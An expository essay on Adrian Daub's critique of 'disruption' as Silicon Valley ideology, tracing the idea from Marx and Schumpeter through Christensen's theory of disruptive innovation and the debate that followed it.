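# Adrian Daub's critique of "disruption" as Silicon Valley ideology

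## Daub's book and Schumpeter's creative destruction

In the technology industry, "disruption" loosely means overturning an industry or an institution, and it is usually meant as praise. Adrian Daub, a literary scholar at Stanford University, argues that the idea descends from "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the process by which new products, methods and forms of organisation keep destroying old ones and so drive capitalism. Schumpeter had grave doubts about where this process would lead. Daub argues that people dropped those doubts as the idea spread, until they could use it to excuse whatever a disrupting company did. He criticises the popular use of the word, not the narrower theory of disruptive innovation that the business scholar Clayton Christensen developed in the 1990s.

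Daub teaches comparative literature and German studies, and much of his earlier work concerns nineteenth-century culture, including *Four-Handed Monsters*, a book about piano duets. He has also directed Stanford's Clayman Institute for Gender Research. He reads Silicon Valley's slogans as a critic, not as an economist or business historian, and asks where they come from and what people do with them.

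Daub published *What Tech Calls Thinking* in October 2020 with FSG Originals, in a series produced with the technology magazine *Logic*. The book has a chapter on each of seven concepts: dropping out, content, genius, communication, desire, disruption and failure. Daub asks how changes made by a few companies come to seem plausible to everyone else, and then inevitable. A reviewer for Publishers Weekly read him as saying that founders have only a limited understanding of the thinkers they invoke, including Schumpeter. In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an essay on disruption adapted from the book. Another reviewer, whose review Stanford University carries, singled out the pages on Schumpeter as a place where Daub shows well how far an idea is from its "press-kit knock-off", but thought that faith in disruption already belonged to a more naive time. Daub wrote about the industry again in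 *What Tech Calls Governing* (2026).

Daub treats disruption as ideology, meaning a set of ideas that makes an arrangement of power look natural, inevitable or deserved. If people believe a company has broken with everything before it, they will be slower to apply the old rules to it. His method is genealogy, a history of a concept that shows how its meaning and use changed as it passed from one group to another. Such a history depends on the accuracy of each connection it draws, which is a good reason to read Schumpeter alongside Daub.

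### From Marx to Schumpeter

Daub begins with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, they wrote that the bourgeoisie, the class that owns the factories, cannot exist without constantly revolutionising production, and that "uninterrupted disturbance of all social conditions" distinguishes its epoch from earlier ones. Manufacturers who keep their old methods lose to competitors who adopt better ones. Marx and Engels were impressed by the results but expected the process to destroy capitalism. Factories would produce more than markets could absorb, each crisis would lead to a worse one, and the factories would bring together the workers who would eventually overthrow the owners.

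Schumpeter took Marx more seriously than one might expect of a conservative. Born in Austria-Hungary in 1883, he argued with Marxist fellow students in Vienna, served as Austria's finance minister for just over six months in 1919, made and lost a small fortune as an investor, and settled at Harvard in 1932. *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (Schumpeter, 1942) devotes the first of its five parts to Marx. Schumpeter thought Marx had seen industrial change more clearly than any other economist of his time but had misunderstood how it works. As Schumpeter read him, Marx reduced everything to larger masses of capital beating smaller ones, and never separated the capitalist, who owns the money, from the entrepreneur, who does something new with it.

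Schumpeter still drew heavily on Marx. In the chapter on creative destruction, he credits Marx with having stressed long before that capitalism is an evolutionary process, and Kurz (2012) traces even "new combinations", one of Schumpeter's best-known terms, back to Marx. But because Schumpeter puts the entrepreneur at the centre, he treats upheaval as the way a capitalist economy renews itself rather than as a sign of its breakdown.

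### How creative destruction works

Schumpeter writes that capitalism "never can be stationary". In his account, wars, population growth and monetary instability all affect it, but new goods, new methods of production or transport, new markets and new ways of organising firms keep it moving. He describes the path from the charcoal furnace to the modern one, or from the mail-coach to the aeroplane, as a history of revolutions from within, and calls this process "mutation", a term he borrows from biology.

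A cycle can start when a firm has something the others lack. For a while it is the only seller, or nearly, and can charge high prices. The standard theory of Schumpeter's day counted this as a loss to the public, since a monopolist sells less at a higher price. Schumpeter thought the high profits attracted investment, because investors back untried projects when a few succeed spectacularly. In the prosperous 1920s, he notes, about half of American corporations lost money, broke even or earned too little to have justified the effort. If rivals could copy every novelty at once, hardly anyone would pay to develop one. He therefore defended patents, trade secrets and, in some conditions, even cartels. These slow a firm's rivals in the short run but may speed up the economy over decades, much as drivers go faster in cars that have brakes.

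The monopoly is temporary because somebody else arrives with a better product, a cheaper method or a new type of organisation. This kind of competition threatens the existence of incumbents (the firms already established in the market), whereas ordinary price competition only reduces their profits. Schumpeter compared the first to bombarding a door and the second to forcing it. Even the possibility of such a challenge keeps managers alert. When it comes, incumbents must spend their profits on catching up or go out of business. The challenger's advantage then shrinks as others imitate it, and in time it becomes an incumbent facing a new challenger. Schumpeter called this process a "perennial gale".

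Schumpeter's most striking figures come from aluminium. The Aluminum Company of America was about as close to a single seller as he could find, and between 1890 and 1929 the price of its basic product fell by some 88 per cent while output rose from 30 metric tons to 103,400. He concluded that even a monopolist has to keep working to hold its position. The case shows that a dominant firm can cut prices and expand, but not how smaller producers would have done in its place, and he knew he had no experiment to settle the matter.

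Replacements of this kind come in bursts. Schumpeter identified one long wave from the 1780s to the early 1840s, a second that ran until 1897 and a third that peaked around 1911. The economy booms while firms are building the new things, then falls into depression when the results reach the market and drive out obsolete producers. Losses and unemployment therefore come before cheap goods. He thought the trade-off was good for most people in the end, because capitalism typically makes goods that queens already had, such as silk stockings, affordable for factory girls.

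Schumpeter qualified this praise. In a footnote, he says that a long view of creative destruction should change one's judgement of economic performance but not one's moral judgement. He detested Roosevelt's policies, but he did not regard his defence of big business as a case against state regulation as such. An executive who cites creative destruction as a reason to be left alone is therefore drawing a conclusion that Schumpeter did not. Thomas McCraw points out in an essay on *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* that Schumpeter never proposed a programme of economic reform, because he believed that doing so compromised scientific work.

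Daub's textbook case is the video chain Blockbuster and its challenger Netflix. Blockbuster opened in Dallas in 1985, when most video shops were small and independent. Its stores were large and well stocked, and by 2004 it had about 9,000 of them. In many towns it came close to the temporary monopoly that Schumpeter's theory describes, and it charged customers for late returns. Netflix, founded in 1997, sent DVDs by post and had no shops to rent. It soon let subscribers keep DVDs as long as they liked for a flat monthly fee. Blockbuster responded by starting a postal service and dropping most of its late fees, but it still had to pay for its stores. In 2007 Netflix began streaming films over the internet, so customers no longer needed discs. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010. By the end of the 2010s Netflix was the incumbent, and Disney was launching a rival streaming service.

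Netflix's displacement of Blockbuster closely fits Schumpeter's account. He argued that the competition that matters in retailing comes from chain stores, mail-order houses and other new types of seller, and hardly at all from more shops of the old type. Blockbuster was a chain store that displaced local shops, and Netflix in its first decade was a mail-order house. But people choose this example because it fits, so while it illustrates the mechanism well, it provides little evidence about how often newcomers win or whether the public gains when they do.

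### Daub's reading against Schumpeter's text

The phrase "creative destruction" is usually credited to Schumpeter, but the idea is older. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote in 1842 that the passion for destruction is also a creative one. Reinert and Reinert (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Economics*, argue that the idea entered the social sciences through Friedrich Nietzsche, that it has older roots in Indian philosophy, and that the German economist Werner Sombart was the first to use the term. Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra (2026), in *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction*, read Sombart's *Krieg und Kapitalismus* ("War and Capitalism", 1913) page by page and found that he never used the German expression, though he did describe the mechanism. In one passage he explains how the destruction of Europe's forests pushed people towards coal and coke.

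The search covered only one of Sombart's books, and the phrase may appear in his other writings, so the question of who coined it remains open. The answer matters very little for Daub, because he is tracing what became of Schumpeter's idea. An earlier origin would extend that history further back without changing the rest of it.

Daub is less convincing when he says that Schumpeter accepted Marx's falling rate of profit. Marx divided capital into *c*, spent on plant and materials, and *v*, spent on wages, and held that only labour creates surplus value, *s*. The rate of profit is then *s*/(*c* + *v*). If the surplus always equals the wage bill, 100 in plant and 100 in wages gives a rate of 100/200, or 50 per cent. If owners mechanise until they have 300 in plant for every 100 in wages, the rate drops to 25 per cent. Schumpeter rejected the premises, including the labour theory of value, and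 wrote that the overall rate of profit "need not fall in the long run" for this reason or any other. He argued instead that individual firms are insecure, because a firm's profit lasts only until somebody brings out something better.

The mistake is understandable, because Schumpeter defended his own claim in a 1946 preface that profits tend to vanish in the long run. By profits he meant only the reward for successful innovation, which he expected to dwindle as research departments turned innovation into teamwork and routine. Daub can therefore still say that Schumpeter foresaw declining profits, but not for Marx's reason. This correction weakens the link between Marx and Schumpeter but barely affects the one between Schumpeter and Silicon Valley.

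Daub explains Schumpeter's forecast of socialism by the strain of constant change: people find the upheaval disorienting, and it invites regulation. Part of this explanation is in Schumpeter's book. He thought that steady improvement which people take for granted, together with personal insecurity which they resent, was the best recipe for social unrest, and he expected public policy to grow hostile enough to seriously impede business. But his answer to whether capitalism can survive, "No. I do not think it can", rests on a longer argument. In his introduction to the book, the sociologist Richard Swedberg finds its main theme in articles Schumpeter wrote in the 1920s.

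Schumpeter thought success, rather than economic failure, would undermine capitalism. He calculated that if American output available for consumption kept growing at 2 per cent a year, average income would double from about $650 in 1928 to about $1,300 fifty years later, at constant prices, and poverty by the standards of his day would practically disappear. Entrepreneurs had mattered because they could push new things through against resistance. Now teams of trained specialists were producing innovations to order, and the public, far from being disoriented, was so used to novelty that resistance to new things merely because they were new had "well-nigh vanished". Large, bureaucratic firms would make the entrepreneur superfluous, so in his view the Vanderbilts and Rockefellers had done more for socialism than the agitators who preached it.

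Schumpeter also thought the business class was losing its protectors. He believed that businessmen ruled badly and had prospered under aristocrats who governed on their behalf. The stock exchange, he remarked, is a poor substitute for the Holy Grail. Capitalism had undermined those aristocrats, and it was now reducing the number of small proprietors, whose votes and example had sustained private property. Shareholders would not fight for their shares as owners had once fought for their factories. Universities were also producing more graduates than there were suitable posts, and the disappointed ones became intellectuals who lived by criticism. They gave the labour movement its theories and staffed the political bureaus. Governments could not silence them without destroying freedoms that businessmen also needed.

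Writing after the collapse of the Soviet Union, Swedberg observed that Schumpeter's forecast seemed totally wrong. Schumpeter had been careful to call it a statement of tendencies, and he regarded a century as a short run. His fears matter more to Daub's critique than his accuracy does, and his fuller argument helps Daub in one respect. If Schumpeter had worried only about disorientation and regulation, a public that had learned to enjoy change and a government that kept out of the way might have reassured him, but they would not have eased his other fears. Admirers who kept the idea of creative destruction and dropped the forecast therefore discarded more than Daub says they did.

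Schumpeter's book also weakens Daub's argument in one respect. Schumpeter held that rational argument cannot effectively answer political criticism of capitalism, because the motives behind the criticism are not rational. In his view, intellectuals grow more hostile with every capitalist achievement, and their indignation no more follows from the facts than a lover's feelings follow from the virtues of the beloved. Anyone who accepts this can treat a protest as a by-product of success without asking whether the protesters have a point. Schumpeter drew a gloomy conclusion from this view, though a founder might find it flattering. But he was explaining critics away decades before Silicon Valley took up the idea of creative destruction, and to that extent Daub overdraws the contrast between Schumpeter's doubts and Silicon Valley's complacency.

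## Christensen's disruptive innovation and the gap in the genealogy

The business vocabulary of disruption comes more from Clayton Christensen, who taught at Harvard Business School, than from Schumpeter. *Disruptive Technologies* (Bower and Christensen, 1995) begins with market leaders that fell behind when technologies or markets changed, such as Xerox, which let Canon create the market for small copiers, and Sears, which gave way to Wal-Mart. Christensen set out the theory at length in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his sense, a disruptive innovation starts at the cheap end of a market, or among people who bought nothing before, and improves until it displaces established firms.

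Christensen wanted to know why well-run companies fail. Before managers back a new product, they ask whether their customers want it, how large the market will be and whether it will make money. Bower and Christensen argued that the better managers become at asking these sensible questions, the more existing customers control what the company invests in. The best customers want improved versions of what they already buy. Christensen called such an improvement a sustaining innovation, however radical the technology behind it. A cheaper and worse product fails on all three questions, so the incumbent leaves it to newcomers willing to serve a small market. By the time the product is good enough for the incumbent's customers, the newcomers already know how to make it.

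### The disk-drive case

A friend advised Christensen to copy geneticists, who study fruit flies because a generation lasts only a day. He chose to study makers of computer disk drives, whose new products replaced old ones unusually fast. His later co-author Michael Raynor writes in *Of waves and ripples* (2014) that Christensen collected data on every drive introduced worldwide between 1977 and 1989.

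Christensen first suspected that firms failed because they could not keep up with the technology, as if they were climbing a mudslide. The data did not support this. Incumbents coped well with difficult technical changes when their customers wanted the results, and lost their position over smaller drives that their customers did not want. Around 1980 the leading firms sold 8-inch drives to makers of minicomputers, which were machines for businesses, universities and government departments. Seagate, a newcomer, brought out a 5.25-inch drive in 1980. Christensen's book compares the two as they stood in 1981:

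| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach stored data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price per drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

A minicomputer maker had no good reason to buy the smaller drive, which held a sixth as much, was about five times slower and cost four times as much per megabyte. But the makers of the first desktop computers needed a small, light drive with a low total price, and they could accept 10 megabytes. Their orders paid for improvements to the smaller drive.

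The outcome then depended on how fast customers' capacity needs grew and how fast engineers could increase the capacity of the drives. Suppose minicomputer buyers need 40 megabytes and their needs grow by 20 per cent a year, while the small drive starts at 10 megabytes and grows by 50 per cent a year. After six years, buyers need about 119 megabytes and the drive holds about 114. A year later it holds more than they need, so they begin to choose it for its size and price, even if the 8-inch drive still holds more. Makers of 5.25-inch drives supplanted the 8-inch firms in roughly this way. The same had happened earlier with 14-inch drives. Mainframe makers had no use for the first 8-inch drives, but every firm that made 14-inch drives eventually failed, according to Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*.

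The 5.25-inch drive is an example of new-market disruption because it first sold to people the incumbents did not serve. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor distinguished this from low-end disruption, in which a newcomer offers a good-enough product to an incumbent's least profitable customers. Nucor entered the American steel industry by making reinforcing bars in small, cheap mills, then moved into more valuable kinds of steel. New-market products can be expensive. Raynor points out that early mobile phones cost far more than landlines but worked where landlines did not. In both kinds of disruption, the newcomer avoids the incumbent's best customers at first. A newcomer that immediately pursues those customers with a better product is attempting a sustaining innovation, and is unlikely to succeed according to Christensen's theory.

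### Christensen and Schumpeter compared

Schumpeter explained how a whole economy renews itself, while Christensen explained why competent firms lose particular markets. A product that is better than its rivals from the start and ruins them is creative destruction for Schumpeter but a sustaining innovation for Christensen. Many cases fit both accounts. Schumpeter's theory covers Netflix's victory over Blockbuster, and Christensen's helps explain why Blockbuster responded so late. Netflix began with film enthusiasts and people who had no video shop nearby. Blockbuster's regular customers wanted a new release that evening, which Netflix could not provide by post, so Blockbuster concentrated on stocking more new releases. Streaming then let Netflix customers watch films without waiting for the post.

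Schumpeter and Christensen also differ about who loses. In Schumpeter's process, workers lose their jobs and, he predicted, the business class itself would eventually become superfluous. Christensen's theory is about incumbent companies and barely covers their employees. Even the incumbents may survive. Raynor notes that no major American landline company went bankrupt because of mobile phones.

Schumpeter gave managers no method for escaping the gale of creative destruction, but Christensen thought they could prepare for disruption, chiefly by giving the new business to a separate unit that could accept small early sales. The telephone companies that did best out of mobile phones had separated their mobile divisions this way. In Guy Kawasaki's *What It Takes to Create Epic Disruption with Scott Anthony*, Anthony, a former student of Christensen's, says that large technology firms have since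 learned to ride one wave of disruption after another. He is not sure this is good, because an economy gets some of its energy from the fall of old firms. Schumpeter worried similarly about large companies that made innovation routine.

Schumpeter expected capitalism to give way to socialism. Christensen was not asking whether capitalism can survive, and his theory has no end point. It does not predict constant upheaval either. Raynor writes that an industry may settle down once a wave of improvement has passed, as the disk-drive industry did after the 1980s.

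### Christensen's place in Daub's account

In his *Guardian* essay, Daub goes from Schumpeter to Richard Nolan and David Croson, management writers of the 1990s who took up "creative destruction", and never names Christensen. *The Shallowness of What Tech Calls Thinking* (2021), a short review of his book in Current Affairs, describes the disruption chapter as drawing on Marx and Schumpeter. It does not mention Christensen either, but a review this short could have left him out even if the book discusses him.

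Omitting Christensen is defensible if Daub is tracing an attitude rather than a word. Christensen took the idea of technological trajectories from the economist Giovanni Dosi, who published it in 1982, and tested it on disk drives. Christensen is not an obvious link between Schumpeter and a founder who talks about creative destruction. Including him would complicate the genealogy, because the word and the attitude would then have partly separate histories.

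Even so, Daub's genealogy would gain from including Christensen. He began by warning incumbents, and Andy Grove, the head of Intel, an established company, appeared with him on the cover of *Forbes* in 1999. By 2003 Christensen and Raynor were also explaining how to succeed by disrupting others, and in 2006 Christensen wrote that the problem had been business models, not technology. This made the theory much easier to apply outside manufacturing. Between 2008 and 2011 he co-wrote books applying it to schools, health care and universities. People who call for the disruption of education may use the term carelessly, but Christensen applied it to education before they did.

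Christensen's circle also softened Schumpeter's phrase "creative destruction." Sociology Lens' *What does 'disruptive innovation' disrupt?* reports that Christensen and Stuart Hart, who wrote about business in poor countries, described disruptive innovation as "creative creation" instead. They reasoned that in a poor country the alternative to a new product is often no product at all. Raynor used the phrase too, because he thought Schumpeter had explained the destruction but not the creation. The phrase fits a family buying its first telephone much better than a steelworker whose employer loses its market to a mini-mill. Daub could have used it as an example, from business scholarship, of admirers who kept the creation and forgot the destruction.

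The history of Christensen's theory also reveals a fear that is easy to miss in founders' accounts. Christensen gave up the mudslide as an explanation of failure, but he still assumed that technology changes fast and without pause. A 2014 internal report at the *New York Times* drew heavily on his theory and began with the worry that the newspaper was falling behind in getting its journalism to readers. A few years later, the director of the Joint European Disruptive Initiative, a French-German body that promotes high-risk research, said that disruption had once been a luxury and was now essential to survival. The initiative wants spectacular breakthroughs, which have little to do with cheap products that slowly improve. An official who uses the word out of anxiety can still conclude, like a founder who uses it to boast, that there is no time for objections.

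### The dispute over the theory

In June 2014 the Harvard historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in the *New Yorker*. *A Note about Sources* (Lepore 2014), her bibliography for the essay, lists company reports, newspaper articles, industry histories and interviews with disk-drive engineers. She used such material to re-examine Christensen's cases, and objected that he had handpicked them. In Slate's summary, she found that Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a victim of the next generation of smaller drives, was still a leader in the industry, while many of the newcomers had disappeared. She thought labour problems explained US Steel's difficulties better than mini-mills did. She also argued that the theory was circular, because under it any firm that failed must have failed to disrupt.

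Much of the disk-drive argument depends on how success is defined. Christensen counted a firm as successful if its revenue reached $50 million, in 1987 dollars, in any year from 1977 to 1989, whatever happened to it afterwards. Raynor replied that every definition of business success is arbitrary, since all firms fail in the end, and that Lepore had not shown that a different threshold would change the findings. He is right that she would need to show this to overturn the result. But a firm that sells $50 million of drives and then collapses proves only that the new market existed. The theory frightens executives because it also claims that newcomers go on to replace incumbents for long, which such a firm does not prove.

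Raynor's reply on steel is stronger. In 1966 US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion and Nucor had $21 million. By 2012 Nucor was slightly ahead, with $19.4 billion against $19.3 billion, and it had been more profitable for decades. These figures rebut the suggestion that US Steel's size refutes the theory, but they do not show why Nucor won, so they do not rule out Lepore's explanation that labour problems were the cause.

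The iPhone is the most awkward case for the theory. In 2007 Christensen predicted that it would fail, because he saw it as a sustaining innovation aimed at Nokia's customers. After Lepore raised this, Christensen told a *Businessweek* journalist that it had been a disruptive product that competed with the laptop, according to Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds*. Raynor, in his reply to Lepore, still listed the iPhone as a sustaining innovation that had succeeded against the odds. If the theory's two best-known advocates can disagree about how to classify a product seven years after its launch, it is hard to be confident that an ordinary manager can classify a new one in advance.

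Raynor says that people can use the theory to make predictions. The theory predicts only that newcomers on a disruptive path are more likely to succeed, and he tested this by asking business students and executives to guess which of a set of new businesses launched by Intel had survived. Knowing the theory improved their accuracy by up to 50 per cent. This is better evidence than more hand-picked examples, but it covers only one company's ventures and comes from a co-author of the theory, and the 50 per cent figure is the best result, not the typical one.

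In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined the theory's own examples in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They took 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used and asked industry experts whether each showed four elements of the theory: the incumbents were making sustaining innovations, had overshot what customers needed, could have responded to the newcomer, and foundered because of it. Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, had all four. The experts were judging with hindsight, and Raynor's claim about the odds of success could be true even if the full sequence were rare. But Christensen and Raynor chose these cases as illustrations, so most of them should have fit. The result suggests that disruption does happen as the theory describes, but in far fewer cases than Christensen and Raynor thought.

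Stratechery's *Critiquing Disruption Theory* accepts Christensen's account of new-market disruption but doubts that low-end disruption works in consumer markets. A company buying aircraft can list and measure what it needs, and won't keep paying for more. Someone choosing a phone may care about qualities that nobody can list, so a cheaper phone may never become good enough.

### Why the narrow definition does not answer Daub

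Defenders of the theory usually reply that its critics have confused it with a slogan. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald complained in 2015 that many people who speak of disruption have never read a serious work on it, and use the word "in support of whatever it is they wish to do". In *Epic Disruptions* (2025), Scott Anthony tries to correct such misunderstandings. According to a May 2026 reviewer for ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, the book's test is whether an innovation transforms or creates a market by making complicated things simple and expensive things affordable. Anthony applies this to the printing press, the Model T, disposable nappies and Julia Child's cookery. The test is clear but looser than Christensen's 1997 version, since it leaves out the incumbent that listens too closely to its customers. Anthony also remarks that every disruption he has studied follows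 the plot of a hero who suffers a setback and emerges triumphant, a pattern people are likely to find when they select their cases from completed successes.

Daub could accept everything Christensen and his colleagues say about misuse, since they made nearly the same complaint five years before he did. But they wanted to protect the theory from the slogan, while Daub wants to know what the slogan does for the people who repeat it. Proving or refuting Christensen's account of how small disk drives displaced larger ones would not help answer that question, because hardly anyone who praises disruption is relying on the disk-drive data.

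A strict definition of disruption can still do some good by depriving a company of prestige borrowed from the theory, as when Christensen denied that Uber was disruptive in his sense. But the verdict depends on where a company found its first customers, not on how it treats its workers. Raynor says that the theory implies no preference for disruptive innovations over sustaining ones, or for the new over the old.

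Lepore came closer to Daub's concern when she wrote that schools, hospitals and newspapers have obligations to the people they serve that disk-drive makers do not. Raynor answered that lawyers, engineers and accountants have professional obligations too, so anyone who objects on these grounds is objecting to free-market capitalism rather than to disruption theory. That may be a fair defence of Christensen, but it does not weaken the critique by Daub, who starts his history with Marx and Engels.

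## How disruption becomes a self-justifying story

Daub wants to know what people gain by calling something disruption. His answer is that they get a self-justifying story, meaning an account in which every outcome, including harm and protest, counts as support for the person telling it. He writes as an essayist and does not set the argument out formally, but it comes down to six premises:

1. People who praise disruption keep Schumpeter's picture of constant upheaval but drop the end he foresaw.
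2. They turn his description into an excuse for harm, and later into a goal worth celebrating.
3. They no longer watch the upheaval but cause it, and they hold that whatever they displace "had it coming".
4. They extend the idea from firms to trades, universities and public services, which they first have to recast as monopolies.
5. They claim the standing of outsiders even when billionaires back them.
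6. They expect rules to bend for them, but treat the same request from the people they displace as weakness.

### From a forecast to a goal

Daub thinks the popular idea of disruption treats upheaval as something that continues without leading to any particular outcome, so all people can do is keep up. Schumpeter thought upheaval led to socialism, an outcome people could ask whether they wanted.

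It can be reasonable to use only part of a theory. Physicists use Newton's laws without his theology, and Schumpeter's admirers have a decent reason to ignore his forecast, since it has failed so far. A word can also change its meaning without the new use being false. Daub's best reply is that he objects to people using Schumpeter's authority to support a confidence Schumpeter did not share, and isn't trying to refute the modern idea by pointing to its origins. This objection is fair but modest, because it takes away their claim to Schumpeter's support without settling whether disruption does more good than harm.

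The change from describing capitalism to excusing managers' decisions matters more. Daub's example is *Creative Destruction*, a 1995 book by Nolan and Croson that sets out a six-stage process for transforming a company and defends downsizing as part of it. When managers cite Schumpeter to defend a round of layoffs, they go beyond describing capitalism and claim that nobody should blame them for those layoffs.

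Nolan and Croson could reply that a company that keeps staff it cannot afford may end up losing all of them. Sometimes that is true, but then the company's accounts justify the layoffs without any appeal to creative destruction. The company needs that appeal only when its accounts are not enough to justify the layoffs, which is when people should be most suspicious of it.

By the time Facebook adopted the motto "move fast and break things", disruption had gone from an excuse to an ambition. Current Affairs quotes Daub's comment that the motto goes beyond surrendering to acceleration and makes it "an ethical imperative". Business books also present disruption as something the reader should do. *After Disruption*, a book about the future of libraries, archives and similar institutions, lists *Disrupt Yourself* (2015), *Do Disrupt* (2017) and two separate books called *Disrupt or Die* (2017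 and 2020), among others. These titles also suggest that Daub makes the mood sound more triumphant than it is, since people who buy *Disrupt or Die* are probably worried about failing.

### Choosing a target

Schumpeter wrote about creative destruction as an observer, and the phrase does not name who does the destroying. "Disrupt" is a verb that needs a subject and an object. When founders claim to be disrupting something, people can ask why they chose that target, and the founders can answer that it was complacent, greedy or obsolete. *Evolution or Revolution 3* (2020), a blog post on Daub's book, quotes his remark that the current use of the term implies that whatever continuity people disrupt "deserved to be disrupted".

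Some disrupted companies deserved it, and few people missed Blockbuster's late fees. Daub can accept this, because his complaint is that the word "disruption" assumes that the target deserved it. Calling a company "ripe for disruption" passes much the same judgment as saying that it charged too much, but gives others nothing to check, whereas they could check a claim of overcharging against the company's prices.

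Disrupters can make a target look guilty by making the present look unbearable, which Daub calls the infomercial effect. Television infomercials tend to show a person failing at a simple household chore until the product arrives. A pitch for disruption can likewise make an ordinary service look so bad that almost any replacement looks like an improvement. It can also exaggerate the target's size. In a passage that *After Disruption* quotes, Daub writes that the disrupter presents "even the most staid cottage industry as a Death Star", the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*.

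The exaggeration is most useful outside business. A university or a health service is not obviously a Goliath, so anyone who wants to disrupt it has to describe it as one. Daub's example is Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and early Facebook investor, who treats universities, healthcare and government as monopolies. On this view, lecturers and nurses belong to a cartel, and competing with them frees the public.

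Describing colleges, hospitals and government as monopolies is partly right. American students can generally use federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions, which makes it hard to start a new kind of college. Many American cities have only a few hospital groups, and patients in an emergency cannot shop around. Daub's argument would be stronger if he conceded this more openly. But thousands of American colleges compete for students, so accreditation is a barrier to entry and does not make any of them a monopoly. Government is a monopoly in some functions, such as making law, but voters can replace the people who run it, which the customers of a private monopoly cannot do. The claim of monopoly therefore needs proof for each institution. The remedy also depends on the institution, and may be looser accreditation for colleges or a blocked merger for hospitals.

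Thiel is a revealing example because he objects to monopoly in universities but not in start-ups. In *Zero to One* (2014) he advises founders to build monopolies because lasting profits pay for ambitious projects, much as Schumpeter had argued. He is also an awkward example for Daub, since the same book calls disruption a "self-congratulatory buzzword". *After Disruption* suggests that this is tactical and that Thiel wants the companies he funds to hide their intentions. Even so, Daub cannot assume that everyone who shares the attitude uses the word.

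### Outsiders with money

In the *Guardian* essay, Daub doubts that we can expect much revolution from someone who represents billions in venture capital. He argues that disrupters make radical gestures but usually only rearrange what already exists. Uber, his favourite example, barely changed the experience of hailing a cab but removed steady jobs and unions. What Works' *Rethinking Our Tech Mythology*, an essay by Tara McMullin, quotes him on the tendency to want to be revolutionary "without, you know, revolutionizing anything". The American Spectator's *Big Tech's Big Utopian Lies*, a friendly review in a conservative magazine, takes him to mean that disrupters are pirates within the existing economic order, not revolutionaries.

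A rich newcomer can still be an outsider in a particular market. Money does not automatically bring a taxi licence, a hospital's trust or a seat on the committee that writes the rules, and established firms do use such things to keep rivals out. That is a good reason to examine the rules, but a poor one for leniency towards the newcomer. We usually make allowances for outsiders when they are weak, and a company that can afford to lose money for years to win customers is not weak. Companies also tend to keep calling themselves outsiders after it has stopped being true. *After Disruption* points out that upstarts which attacked the old gatekeepers of music, film and publishing have become a few platform monopolies with more central control than the gatekeepers had.

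The demand for special treatment usually rests on novelty. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *What Tech Calls Thinking Quotes*, Daub grants that many of the technologies are truly novel, but he disputes the suggestion by companies that the usual categories therefore no longer apply, "when in fact standard analytic tools largely apply just fine". He thinks this disenfranchises people who have studied similar problems for years, including academics, union organisers and journalists. Elsewhere in the book, he remarks that people treat a taxi company losing money and Uber losing money as different things.

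Old rules do sometimes fit new services badly. A city may have limited the number of cabs for reasons that no longer hold, but then it can lift the limit for taxi firms as well. Daub objects to the double standard of calling a company visionary when it asks for an exemption and calling drivers afraid of the future when they ask for protection from that company. *Evolution or Revolution 3* also quotes him as saying that one should be as sceptical of people who call something unprecedented a mere continuation as of people who call everything totally new. The blog post itself goes further and treats novelty and continuity as alternative descriptions of the same thing for different audiences. That may hold for advertising, but a court deciding whether a driver is an employee must choose one description, and its choice will leave either the driver or the company worse off.

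Daub connects this appetite for novelty with forgetting, and calls disruption a form of "creative amnesia". His book begins by describing a place that "likes to pretend its ideas don't have any history" (extract published by FSG Originals). The idea that action depends on forgetting comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who argued in an 1874 essay on the uses of history that a person who could forget nothing would be unable to act. He wrote that anyone who does something new is unjust to what lies behind them and recognises only the rights of what is about to exist.

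Forgetting the past can help a founder, since someone who had studied every failed delivery company might never start one. But Nietzsche thought that people and cultures need memory as much as forgetting. A founder may benefit from ignoring the history of labour disputes, but that does not mean a regulator should ignore it.

### Why no outcome counts against the disrupter

Put together, the premises give a defender of disruption something to say whatever happens:

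| What happens | What a defender can say |
|---|---|
| The incumbent collapses | It was complacent and deserved to |
| The incumbent survives | It is a monopoly, so the fight must continue |
| The newcomer collapses | Failure is a step towards the next success |
| Workers lose pay or security | Progress has costs, and resisting it is futile |
| Experts or unions object | They are protecting their own position |
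| The service hardly changes | The old categories miss what is new about it |

Each reply is sometimes correct, but opposite results lead to the same verdict, so nobody can use the results to judge whether a particular disruption was a good idea. The reply about failure comes from another chapter of Daub's book. In a sentence from that chapter that What Works quotes, he writes that people who treat failures as stepping-stones forget that for many of us "these stones don't lead anywhere". A driver who borrowed money for a car may not be able to try again as a founder with rich parents can.

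The reply to experts and unions does the most damage, because it dismisses the people best placed to notice a mistake. *After Disruption* gives a clear example from Clay Shirky's *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), a popular book about the internet. Shirky compared professional publishers with the scribes who copied books by hand before printing. He wrote that when the press arrived, the scribes' defenders cared more about preserving the scribes' way of life than about the purpose it served. He may well be right about the scribes, but the comparison lets readers dismiss any editor or journalist who defends their work today, whatever the defence is. *After Disruption* replies that publishers also choose manuscripts, pay authors and improve texts, which a website does not do just by making text public. Readers who have already decided that this reply is only a dying trade protecting itself cannot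 judge it on its merits.

Daub describes a similar pattern in his 2026 book. In an excerpt in Stanford University's *New book takes on the dominance of Silicon Valley billionaires*, he recalls the investor Marc Andreessen writing in April 2020 that every Western institution had been unprepared for the pandemic. Andreessen seemed to exempt people like himself. Daub concludes that for such people the crisis "only served to confirm Silicon Valley's own self-image", although many of the industry's promised remedies had come to nothing.

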